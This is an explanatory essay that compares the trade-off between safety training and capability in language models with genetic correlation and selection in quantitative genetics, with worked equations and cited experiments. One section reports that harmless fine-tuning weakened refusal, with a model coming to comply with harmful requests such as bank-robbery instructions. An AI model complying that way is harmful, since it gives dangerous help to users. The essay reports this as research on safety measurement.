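# Shared weights and the limits of separately tuning safety and capability

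## Shared weights, and what it would mean to tune safety and capability separately

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Most of its abilities come from its weights, adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that the program uses in the multiplications and additions that turn an input into an output. The same weights produce a model's skill at algebra and its refusal to explain how to rob a bank. Developers would like to adjust safety and capability separately, making a model safer without making it less capable, or more capable without making it less safe. Plant and animal breeders have long faced the same difficulty, and geneticists measure how closely two inherited traits go together with a number called the genetic correlation.

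In this literature, capability means how well a model does a useful task such as mathematics or coding. Safety could mean many things, but most experiments measure only how often the model refuses harmful requests or how often it gives harmful answers.

### Weights, gradients and kinds of training

The weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. At each layer of the network the program takes a list of numbers that represents the text so far, multiplies it by a matrix and passes the result on. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Training begins from a measure of performance, for instance the probability that the model gives to the correct next word, and computes for every weight how fast the measure would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, the direction in weight space along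 which the measure rises fastest. A training step then moves each weight in proportion to its slope:

new weight = old weight + step size × slope

Practical training programs rescale these moves, but they still move all the weights at once. A weight moves if its slope is not zero, regardless of what else it does, so other behaviours that use it may change too. Coupling is the tendency of a change in one behaviour to cause a change in another.

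Pretraining repeats this step across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights with a smaller, chosen set of data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into an assistant in three stages. They first trained it on answers that hired labellers had written, then trained a second model to predict which of several answers labellers would prefer, and finally used those predictions as a reward for further training. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, while the first and third stages, which changed the assistant's own weights, took 4.9 and 60, together less than 2 per cent as much.

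Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful conduct. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists three common forms: imitation of safe answers to malicious requests, training on pairs of a harmful and a harmless answer, and reinforcement learning with a reward for safety. All three work the same way as fine-tuning on mathematics, in that the same update rule changes the same weights and only the data and the objective differ. Safety can also be trained before fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic alignment data to the pretraining mix, with a marginal effect on general capabilities.

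LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original matrix W₀ and train only an addition to it, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. BA has an entry for every weight in the matrix, so all of them can change, but LoRA restricts the pattern of the changes. After training, a developer can permanently add BA to W₀, which leaves the model with a single set of weights again.

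### One weight, two behaviours

A hypothetical network has a weight w₁ that passes on a signal meaning roughly "this text calls for a sequence of steps". The signal helps the network solve 3x + 5 = 20 and recognise that someone who asks how to rob a bank wants a workable plan. If w₁ were the only weight behind both behaviours, retuning one would also change the other.

Suppose a second weight, w₂, also contributes to both behaviours, so that the network's skill at equations is M = w₁ + w₂ and its recognition of harmful requests is H = w₁ − 2w₂. The gradient of H is (1, −2), so a safety update with step size 0.1 raises w₁ by 0.1 and lowers w₂ by 0.2. Recognition of harm improves by 0.5 and skill at equations falls by 0.1. If the developer instead raises w₁ by 0.15 and lowers w₂ by 0.15, H improves by 0.45 and M does not change. The developer can therefore avoid any loss of skill at equations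 by giving up a tenth of the safety gain, even though both weights affect both behaviours and both change.

If H were instead w₁ − w₂, the ordinary safety step would leave M unchanged without correction. If H were −w₁ − w₂, the two behaviours would be exact opposites and no correction could help. The weights are equally shared in all these networks, so whether separate tuning is possible depends on how each behaviour combines them, not on sharing alone.

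*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for models that reason at length before they answer. The rule multiplies each weight's safety slope by its reasoning slope and adds up the products. To a first approximation, a small safety step reduces reasoning performance only if this total, the inner product of the two gradients, is negative. (In the example it is 1×1 + (−2)×1 = −1.) When the total is negative, the method removes just enough of the safety step to bring it to zero, which is the correction made above. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) bases a formal tax rate on a similar overlap between directions. The rule has limits that the two-weight example does not show. It treats the network as linear near its present weights, but the resulting error grows with the square of the step size, and training takes many steps. It also protects only the reasoning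 that the developer measures.

An experiment by Mou and colleagues gives direct evidence that the choice of update matters even when the weights are shared. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on the same safety examples in two ways. Full fine-tuning cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) from 18.3 to 0.05 per cent, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 45.8 to 32.6. LoRA cut the jailbreak rate to 0.45 per cent and lowered the mathematics score only to 45.6. The result was less clean on another model, Mistral-7B, where LoRA safety training lowered a general knowledge score from 56.8 to 53.4. Still, shared weights alone can hardly explain Llama's loss in mathematics, since it nearly disappeared when the training method changed.

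### Adding safety, and adding skill

Separate tuning involves two tasks: adding safety without losing skill, and adding skill without losing safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) saw both fail when a model was trained first to reason and then to be safe. They compared an ordinary 32-billion-weight model with s1.1-32B, a version that other researchers had trained to reason, and then gave the reasoning model safety training with one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning.

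| Model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers to harmful questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain instead | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the model's accuracy and its harmfulness, and safety training then lowered both. DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training, though some of that loss may come from the dataset's format, since a thousand examples of short, fixed reasoning also train a model to reason briefly. On another reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by only about one point. Huang and colleagues suspect that the SafeChain data did less damage there because it resembled the model's own output. The reduction in harmful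 answers was also smaller.

The most thorough measurements for the opposite task come from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data, and counted how often each complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning seven of the models with LoRA on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, weakened refusal in all 21 resulting versions. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, mostly did not. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to give instructions for robbing a bank before fine-tuning. It began to list them after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after training on 1,600 GSM8K problems.

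Cao and colleagues also looked inside. They fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal activity, froze it, and applied it to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request it still told harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138, including a model that complied with 91.7 per cent of the harmful ones. So the invented network above was too simple in one respect: recognising harm and refusing to help are themselves two behaviours, and here training weakened refusal while the information needed for recognition stayed put. (Whether the models still use that information is another matter, as Cao and colleagues point out.)

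The two tasks fall to different people with different resources. A developer who adds safety has safety data and can run the usual capability tests before release. A company that adapts a finished model to its own work may have no safety data, and no particular reason to check whether the model still refuses requests the company would never make. Success at one task also does not carry over to the other. Mou and colleagues used LoRA to add safety to Llama-3.1-8B with almost no loss of capability, but when Cao and colleagues used LoRA to train the same model on three harmless instruction datasets, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.7 per cent to between 34 and 59 per cent.

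This seems odd because the inner product of the two gradients is the same in either order. If a safety step doesn't harm mathematics, a small step towards better mathematics shouldn't harm safety, and the GSM8K result in Llama is consistent with this. The most likely explanation for the Alpaca result is that its hundreds of examples teach more than a skill. They also teach the model to do what the user asks, which is close to the opposite of refusing.

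### Impossible, costly or hard to predict

The claim that safety and capability "cannot be tuned separately" may mean any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

Taken literally, it means that no update improves one without harming the other. Some definitions assume this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines the safety tax as something safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" bring. But the survey also reports methods that reduce the loss to a slight one, and a slight loss under the best methods so far does not show that some loss is inevitable. Huang and colleagues say the trade-off "seems" unavoidable, and they tie it to training for reasoning first and safety afterwards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reaches a better-supported conclusion, that the evidence favors measuring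 safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must harm the other.

A weaker claim is that safety and capability can be tuned separately, but with some drawback, which need not be a lower test score. When Mou and colleagues mixed general-purpose examples into full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered much of the lost mathematics performance (42.0, against 32.6 without the mixing), but jailbreaks succeeded 15.3 per cent of the time instead of 0.05 per cent. Finding a good mixture also took work.

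The problem may instead be that nobody knows beforehand what a given training run will do. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. Runs that differed only in their seed varied in harmful compliance by a median of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26. Training on GSM8K, which was harmless in nearly every other model, raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Developers may need to test every run more than they need a better way to separate the two behaviours.

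### The "alignment tax" and four views of it

The usual term for this loss, *alignment tax*, is older than most of these experiments. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that early sense it covered everything extra needed to build an AI system that does what people want, and LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page lists developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested the narrower worry that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of the model's input. Small models became worse at writing code, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, became better. Ouyang and colleagues then used the term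 for the drop in GPT-3's scores on several public language tests after training on human preferences, and found that mixing in some of the original pretraining removed most of the drop. Neither group was training a model to refuse, and Ouyang and colleagues say their models mostly followed harmful instructions, so these early results bear on safety training only by analogy. The term has since narrowed to capability lost as a result of safety training, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) computes as the general score before such training minus the score after it.

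Researchers interpret the evidence in four ways. Some think safety and capability are inseparable because they depend on the same internal mechanisms, so any real change to one disturbs the other. Others, including Mou and colleagues, think the two can be separated if the developer chooses updates that avoid what the capabilities depend on. A third group holds that ordinary training entangles them too thoroughly to separate afterward, and that separation lasts only if developers build it into the network during training. A fourth thinks coupling can be an advantage, since improving capability may also improve safety.

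## How geneticists tell whether one trait can change without another

Animal breeders can estimate whether changing one trait without another is impossible or only slower. A breeder may want hens that lay larger eggs without also getting larger hens. She can use records of related birds to estimate how fast egg size would respond to selection, how much body size would change with it, and how much of the gain in egg size would remain if she held body size fixed. These methods belong to quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as height and weight that vary by degree and usually depend on many genes.

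### Why some traits go together

Charles Darwin noticed that pigeons with short beaks have small feet, but could not explain why. One common cause of such patterns is pleiotropy, the influence of one gene on several traits. For instance, a gene that affects the growth of all bones changes the length of both the legs and the wings.

Two traits can also change together because of linkage, the tendency of genes that sit close together on a chromosome to be inherited together. Suppose one gene affects leg length and its neighbour affects feather colour. If most long-leg variants sit next to dark-feather variants, long-legged birds will tend to be dark, although neither gene affects both traits. A breeder may be able to separate the traits, because chromosomes swap segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm, and a few offspring will inherit the long-leg variant without the dark one. This swapping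 cannot separate the traits if a single gene affects both.

Geneticists can measure how closely two traits are inherited together without knowing which genes are responsible. The additive genetic variance of a trait is roughly the part of its variation that offspring predictably inherit from their parents. The genetic covariance of two traits measures how much their inherited differences vary together. Geneticists estimate both by comparing relatives. In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) mated male butterflies with two females each and measured the eyespots, round markings on the wings, of five daughters from each of 174 families. Daughters of the same father by different mothers share some of his genes, but they don't share a mother or a rearing cage. If the fathers whose daughters had large front eyespots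 also tended to have daughters with large rear eyespots, the two sizes had a positive genetic covariance.

The genetic correlation between two traits is their genetic covariance divided by the square root of the product of their genetic variances, and it lies between −1 and 1. It can differ from the correlation observed in the animals, because good food can make an animal both taller and heavier without any genetic cause.

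The G-matrix is a square table with the additive genetic variance of each trait on the diagonal and the covariances between traits everywhere else. For k traits it holds k(k + 1)/2 different numbers, which is three for two traits and ten for four.

### The breeder's equation

In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande published an equation that predicts how the averages of several traits respond to selection:

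Δz = Gβ

Here z is the list of the population's average trait values, and Δz is the change in that list from one generation to the next. β is the selection gradient, which has one entry per trait. Each entry is the amount by which an individual's relative fitness (its number of offspring, say, divided by the population average) rises for each unit of that trait, while the other measured traits stay the same. G is the G-matrix, which converts selection into inherited change. For two traits the equation is shorthand for a pair of sums:

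Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the variances of the two traits, and G₁₂ is their covariance. The term G₁₂β₁ is the correlated response, the change in trait two that selection on trait one causes.

Each entry in β measures a trait's effect on fitness when the other traits stay the same. If long-winged birds leave more offspring only because they are also heavy, the entry for wing length is zero. Lande and Stevan Arnold showed in 1983 how to estimate β in wild populations by regressing fitness on all the traits together, and Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, credits their paper with starting a "cottage industry" of field studies. The equation predicts change over one generation. Applying it to many generations assumes that G stays roughly constant, which it may not.

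### A slow response and an impossible one

Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and their genetic covariance is 0.6, so their genetic correlation is also 0.6. Selection of strength 1 on trait one alone, β = (1, 0), raises trait one by 1 and trait two by 0.6.

To keep trait two unchanged, a breeder has to select against it. She needs 0.6 × 1 + 1 × β₂ = 0, so β₂ = −0.6. Through the covariance, this counter-selection also reduces trait one's response by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Trait one still rises by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The same arithmetic works for other correlations.

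| Genetic correlation | Rise in trait two without counter-selection | Counter-selection that holds trait two still | Remaining rise in trait one per generation | Generations to raise trait one by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.0975 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | never |

At a correlation of 0.95, the breeder can still get the change she wants, but it takes about ten generations instead of one, or about ten times the selection. At a correlation of 1, both sums equal β₁ + β₂, so the traits change by the same amount no matter what she selects for, how strongly, or for how long. Any correlation below 1 slows the separation without preventing it, and even a correlation of 0.6 leaves nearly two-thirds of the response.

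Estimates of genetic correlations have wide margins of error, so a sample of relatives often cannot distinguish a correlation of 0.95 from a correlation of 1. A more direct test is to breed selectively for a change in one trait without the other and see whether that change occurs.

### Evolvability and autonomy

Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, turned this kind of calculation into measures that work for any number of traits. Evolvability is the response in the direction of selection, per unit of selection, when nothing holds the other traits in place. Conditional evolvability is the response in that direction when selection also prevents the population from straying to either side of it. Autonomy is conditional evolvability divided by evolvability, the fraction of a trait's evolvability that remains when the other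 traits stay fixed. If u is a direction in the space of traits, written as a list of numbers with length 1, then

evolvability: e = uᵀGu

conditional evolvability: c = 1 / (uᵀG⁻¹u)

autonomy: a = c / e

For trait one in the example, u is (1, 0), evolvability is 1, and conditional evolvability and autonomy are both 0.64. The second formula works only if the G-matrix has an inverse, which it does not when the correlation is 1. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, extends the definitions to such cases, where conditional evolvability can be exactly zero. Watanabe also defines autonomy as 1 minus a squared multiple correlation. Autonomy is therefore the share of a trait's genetic variance that the other traits together do not predict. With two traits, it is 1 − r², the formula used for the table above.

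Autonomy is a fraction and does not measure the speed of change. Suppose the breeder selects for a rise in trait one and an equal fall in trait two. With a correlation of 0.6, the autonomy is 1 because the population moves straight along the chosen line. But the evolvability in that direction is only 0.4, so the change is slow, because the population has little inherited variation of that sort.

The result also depends on which traits the investigator holds fixed. Opedal, Hildesheim and Armbruster (2022), in *Evolvability and constraint in the evolution of three‐dimensional flower morphology*, studied a tropical vine whose pollinating bees collect resin from a gland in the blossom. The distances from the gland to the male and female organs determine which bees touch them, while the distance between the organs affects how often the plant pollinates itself. They calculated how far the distance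 between the organs could evolve while the flower's fit to the bee stayed the same, and found considerable room for independent change. Such a calculation leaves out any trait that wasn't measured. Including another trait can reduce the estimated room for independent change or leave it the same, but cannot increase it.

*Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations* treats evolvability as an upper limit on a trait's response to selection and conditional evolvability as a lower limit. Which of the two predicts the response better depends partly on the time span. Evolvability may predict the first few generations well, but as a population moves away from its starting point, selection to keep the correlated traits where they were is likely to slow further change.

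### Many weak correlations

Looking at traits two at a time can make a trait seem freer to change than it is. Suppose trait one has a correlation of 0.3 with each of ten other traits, which are uncorrelated with one another. Keeping any one of the ten constant leaves 91 per cent of trait one's response to selection, but keeping all ten constant leaves only 10 per cent, because the squared correlations add up (1 − 10 × 0.09 = 0.1).

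Even weak correlations between traits can completely prevent selection from changing them in some combinations. Suppose a plant divides a fixed supply of sugar among eleven organs, and its genes affect only the division. Each organ has a genetic variance of 1, and each pair of organs has a correlation of −0.1 because any gain for one organ comes out of the other ten. Selection can enlarge any one organ by slightly shrinking each of the others. But the genetic variance of the total is the sum of eleven variances of 1 and 110 covariance entries of −0.1, which is zero. Selection therefore cannot enlarge all the organs together, or enlarge one while the other ten stay fixed.

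Walsh and Blows (2009), in *Abundant genetic variation + strong selection = multivariate genetic constraints*, use this kind of geometry to explain why traits with genetic variation often fail to respond to strong natural selection. Nearly every trait has genetic variation, and selection is often strong. They conclude that constraints on combinations of traits are probably substantial. According to Wyman (2013), studies of many traits at once typically find combinations with little or no genetic variation, even where each trait alone has plenty. Mezey and Houle point out that if such combinations are common and lasting, variation in a trait does not strongly predict whether it can evolve.

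Geneticists look for blocked combinations by calculating the eigenvectors of the G-matrix. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes these as composite traits with no genetic covariance between them, each with a variance called its eigenvalue. A composite with an eigenvalue of zero cannot respond to selection, and one with a small eigenvalue responds slowly. The population changes most easily along the composite with the largest eigenvalue. In the two-trait example, the composites are "both traits up" and "one up, one down". Their eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4 when the correlation is 0.6, 1.95 and 0.05 when it is 0.95, and 2 and 0 when it is 1. The plant with eleven organs has ten eigenvalues of 1.1 and one of zero.

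### When a correlation speeds adaptation

If the aim is to hold one trait constant, the sign of the correlation doesn't affect how much the other can change. A correlation of −0.6 also leaves a response of 0.64, but the breeder has to select for trait two rather than against it. The sign matters when selection acts on both traits for their own sake.

If the correlation is again 0.6 and selection favours higher values of both traits, with β = (1, 1), each trait rises by 1.6, compared with 1 if they were uncorrelated. If selection favours more of trait one and less of trait two, with β = (1, −1), each moves by only 0.4 in the favoured direction. The same correlation therefore makes adaptation 60 per cent faster in one environment and 60 per cent slower in the other. A negative correlation of the same size reverses the two results.

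Agrawal and Stinchcombe (2009), in *How much do genetic covariances alter the rate of adaptation?*, used published data on real populations to calculate how fast fitness should increase with the measured G-matrix, and again with all the covariances set to zero. They found no net tendency for covariances to slow adaptation, although the data were too uneven for much certainty. Large correlations in a G-matrix are therefore not enough to show a constraint, because their effect also depends on the direction of selection.

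### Ten populations of wild birds

Teplitsky, Tarka and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies*, applied the same test to ten populations of seven bird species that field researchers had followed for more than twelve years. They used four traits: body mass and the lengths of the wing, bill and tarsus (the lower leg). They estimated the G-matrices from family trees of 391 to 6,731 birds, and estimated β by relating the traits to the number of young each bird fledged in a year.

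The genetic correlations were mostly moderate, averaging 0.35, and none of the covariances was negative. The covariances reduced the predicted rate of adaptation by an average of 28 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 15 to 40 per cent. Only four of the ten populations showed a statistically significant reduction when considered individually.

The main reason was that selection acted nearly at right angles to the axis that held about 61 per cent of the genetic variance. That axis roughly corresponds to overall body size, with all four traits increasing together. Among great reed warblers, for example, birds with longer legs and lower body mass raised more young. Teplitsky and colleagues predicted a significant response in both traits when they ignored the correlations, but in neither when they included them. Selection similarly favoured lower mass with longer wings in the flycatchers,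 and lower mass with longer bills in the Savannah sparrows.

These are forecasts from the breeder's equation, and nobody checked them against the birds' later evolution. The study does establish that ordinary correlations can matter when selection acts against them. A 28 per cent reduction is also far from a complete halt, because the remaining axes held nearly 40 per cent of the genetic variance and left the birds some capacity to respond.

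### Longer legs without heavier mice

Larger mammals, from voles to elephants, have longer leg bones. Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues (2014), in *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass*, tried to break this relationship in laboratory mice. They kept two selected lines and a control line that bred at random, each starting with 16 pairs. At eight weeks they weighed every mouse in the selected lines and X-rayed its tibia, or shin bone. They ranked the mice in each family by tibia length and by tibia length relative to body size, added the two ranks, and bred from the male and female with the best totals.

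After 14 generations, mice in the selected lines had tibias 9 to 13 per cent longer than those of control mice, but their body mass did not differ significantly. The genetic correlation between the two traits was 0.40 in one selected line and 0.48 in the other. The formula 1 − r² gives autonomies of 0.84 and 0.77, close to Marchini and colleagues' estimate that up to 80 per cent of the genetic variance in tibia length could evolve independently of mass.

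Body mass stayed the same because the breeding scheme selected against it, much like the −0.6 in the two-trait example. Marchini and colleagues calculated that if the traits had no genetic covariance, the same selection would have reduced body size, measured as the cube root of mass, by 8 to 11 per cent and increased the predicted gain in tibia length by 20 to 30 per cent. If they had selected for heavier mice as well as longer tibias, the predicted gain in length would have been 40 to 60 per cent greater than under the actual scheme, but the mice would have been much larger.

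The equation was only roughly right. The tibias ended up 7.2 per cent shorter than predicted in one line and 2.7 per cent shorter in the other, perhaps because conditions in the mouse colony made both traits shrink in some generations. The separation is still clear, because hardly any control mice had tibias as long as the shortest in the selected lines.

### Eyespots that separate in size but not in colour

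Marchini and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on plants and insects, note that most experiments of this kind have succeeded. The best-known exception involves the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, whose eyespots have a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. Allen and colleagues compared the results of selection on the size of two forewing eyespots with the results of selection on the colour composition, or balance of black and gold, of two hindwing eyespots.

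For each feature, the experimenters selected both eyespots in the same direction in some lines (both large, for instance, or both gold) and in opposite directions in others. Every line had a replicate, and selection lasted ten generations. In the colour experiment, they measured about 200 females per line in each generation and bred from the 40 most extreme. The table gives the rate of response per unit of selection, averaged over the lines and both eyespots.

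| Feature | Genetic correlation between the eyespots (± standard error) | Rate when selected in the same direction | Rate when selected in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Colour | 0.68 ± 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Selecting two eyespots in opposite directions quickly produced butterflies with one large and one small eyespot, a combination absent from the starting population, but none with one distinctly black and one distinctly gold eyespot. Colour did have genetic variation, because selection could easily make both eyespots blacker or both more golden. The size experiment used forewing eyespots and the colour experiment used hindwing eyespots, but this does not explain the different results, because the lines with uncoupled forewing eyespots also came to differ in the relative size of the two hindwing eyespots used in the colour experiment.

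Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to the way eyespots develop. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a chemical signal whose strength largely determines the eyespot's size, and each centre seems to be under partly separate genetic control. Colour depends on how the surrounding tissue responds to the signal, and that response appears to be the same across a large part of the wing. To test this, they pierced the developing wings of butterflies from the black and gold lines at a place where no eyespot normally forms. The damage produced a new eyespot, and its colours differed between the lines even though selection had never acted on that spot. In related species too, eyespots on one wing surface may differ greatly in size but have much the same balance of colours.

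The experiment does not rule out other explanations. Past selection may have caused some of the correlation in size by favouring certain combinations of gene variants, which opposing selection can break up quickly. The starting population may also, by chance, have contained rare variants useful for separating size but none for separating colour.

The breeder's equation may be correct even though the two traits had similar correlations and opposite outcomes, because the estimate for colour is imprecise. Two standard errors above 0.68 is 0.98, a value at which the equation predicts almost no separate response. The developmental explanation also suggests that the true correlation is higher than the estimate. If the whole wing shares one response to the signal, the colour differences between a butterfly's eyespots may be mostly accidents of growth that its offspring do not inherit, and the true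 genetic correlation would be close to 1. The comparison of relatives would then have underestimated the correlation in G, and only the ten generations of selection would have revealed the error.

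## The same equations for a training step

One step of training changes a neural network's behaviours by a matrix multiplied by a list of pressures, much as one generation of selection changes a population's traits in Lande's equation. This follows from calculus alone, but experiments are needed to find out how large the matrix's entries are in a real model and how long they stay the same.

### Coupling as an inner product

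Let θ be the list of a network's weights and z a list of its behaviours, such as its skill at algebra and its tendency to refuse, each measured on a smooth scale. The Jacobian, J, is a table with one row for each behaviour and one column for each weight. Each entry is the slope of a behaviour with respect to a weight, so each row is the gradient of one behaviour. A small change in the weights changes the behaviours by

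Δz ≈ JΔθ

Training tries to lower a loss L, a number that is high when the behaviours are far from what the trainer wants. ∇L is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to the behaviours. If the loss depends on the weights only through those behaviours, the chain rule gives its gradient in weight space as Jᵀ∇L, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. A training step of size η therefore moves the weights by −ηJᵀ∇L, and the behaviours by

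Δz ≈ −ηJJᵀ∇L

This has the form Δz = Gβ, with JJᵀ in place of the G-matrix and −η∇L in place of the selection gradient. The entry of JJᵀ for any two behaviours is the inner product of their gradients. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one behaviour's gradient and corresponds to genetic variance. A behaviour with a long gradient changes a lot when the weights change a little. Dividing an off-diagonal entry by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which corresponds to the genetic correlation.

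In the two-weight network described earlier, skill at equations was M = w₁ + w₂ and recognition of harmful requests was H = w₁ − 2w₂. The gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −2), so JJᵀ has 2 and 5 on its diagonal and −1 off it. The cosine is −1/√10, or about −0.32, and the autonomy of H is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is why protecting M reduced the gain in H by exactly a tenth.

The derivation assumed that the loss acts only through the listed behaviours, which is rarely true. If an unlisted behaviour such as obedience is also rewarded in training, as it probably is with Alpaca's everyday instructions, the listed behaviours will shift for a reason the matrix omits. Breeders have the same problem when selection acts on traits they did not measure.

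### Where others have linked learning and selection

Researchers who study fine-tuning already use the product of Jacobians, which they call the empirical neural tangent kernel. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024) for how training on one prompt changes a model's answer to another. The formula multiplies three terms. The first describes how the training example pushes the model's output, the second is the product of the Jacobians for the two prompts, and the third converts the model's raw scores into log probabilities. When the second term is large, what the model learns from one prompt carries over to the other. The formula applies directly to one token (a word or part of a word), and the paper uses it for the first token of each answer because whole answers are much harder to analyze. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis,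 extends the approach to imitation of written answers, training on preferences and reinforcement learning.

Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives the same matrix from biology. If traits change approximately linearly with small genetic differences, their covariance matrix is JcJᵀ, where c is the covariance matrix of the genes and J holds the derivatives of the traits with respect to the genes. If all the genes vary equally and independently, c is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the trait covariance matrix is proportional to JJᵀ. Vanchurin pairs an organism's genes with a network's weights, and its traits with the activity of the network's neurons. In this analogy, plain gradient descent resembles selection in a population where every gene varies to the same degree.

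A more general treatment comes from Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. Frank starts from the Price equation, which splits the change in any average into a part due to changing frequencies and a part due to changing values, and arrives at

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is a force, usually the slope of performance. The matrix M, which Frank calls the metric, rescales movement in different directions. The term b is a bias, such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. In Lande's equation, M is the covariance matrix of the traits. In plain gradient descent, M treats all directions alike, while Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales each weight separately and adds momentum.

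Frank says that this law "is not an empirical hypothesis". Nearly any rule for improving something in steps fits the equation, so the fit is not evidence that networks and organisms face similar constraints. Frank's θ stands for traits in biology but weights in a network, so for a network his M describes coupling between weights. The coupling between behaviours is JMJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the behaviours with respect to the weights.

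### Young's theory of the alignment tax

The derivation shows how much two behaviours affect each other in one step, but not how much safety a developer can gain in total for a given loss of skill. Young (2026) answers that question in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* under strong simplifying assumptions.

The theory concerns representations rather than weights. A representation is the list of d numbers that a network computes at one of its layers as it reads a text. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these lists, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Moving the representation along the safety direction v makes the model safer. Each capability has a direction c along which it rises fastest. Both v and c have length 1. Safety training shifts the representation by δ. The safety gain ΔS is the inner product of v and δ, and the capability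 change ΔC is the inner product of c and δ.

The shift cannot be longer than a budget B, which represents the penalty, common in training on human preferences, for drifting too far from the model's original outputs. The simplest version of the theory penalizes drift equally in every direction. Young also shows how to adjust the calculation when drift in some directions is penalized more than in others, which changes the angles.

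If α is the angle between v and c, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The formula comes from splitting the shift into a part along c and a part at right angles to c. The first part has length ΔC and contributes ΔC cos α to safety. By Pythagoras, the budget leaves a length of √(B² − ΔC²) for the second part, which increases safety most when it follows the component of v at right angles to c. That component has length sin α, so the second part contributes at most √(B² − ΔC²) sin α.

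With many capabilities, Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of v that lies in the capability subspace, which contains all combinations of the capability directions. The tax rate ranges from 0 to 1. If training must leave every capability unchanged, the largest safety gain is B√(1 − τ), which Young calls tax-free. For a single capability with a cosine of 0.6, τ is 0.36 and the tax-free gain is 0.8B.

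In quantitative genetics terms, τ is the squared multiple correlation between safety and the capabilities, with cosines in place of genetic correlations. So 1 − τ is the autonomy of safety, as Watanabe defines it, when the capabilities stay fixed. Weak overlaps add up, as they do for traits. If ten capabilities are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of 0.3 with safety, the tax-free gain is only 0.32B.

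Young notes that when capabilities overlap, the joint tax rate can be less than the sum of the individual rates. It can also be more. Suppose two capabilities have cosines of 0.1 and 0 with safety, and a cosine of 0.9 with each other. The individual rates add up to 0.01, but the joint rate is 0.053. A developer who checks capabilities one at a time could underestimate the joint tax rate for preserving them all.

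### Why 0.8 in one theory and 0.64 in the other

For a correlation of 0.6, the breeder who held body size constant kept 0.64 of her response, while Young's formula gives 0.8. The coupling is the same in both cases, but the results differ because Young's formula fixes the length of the step and the breeder fixes the strength of selection.

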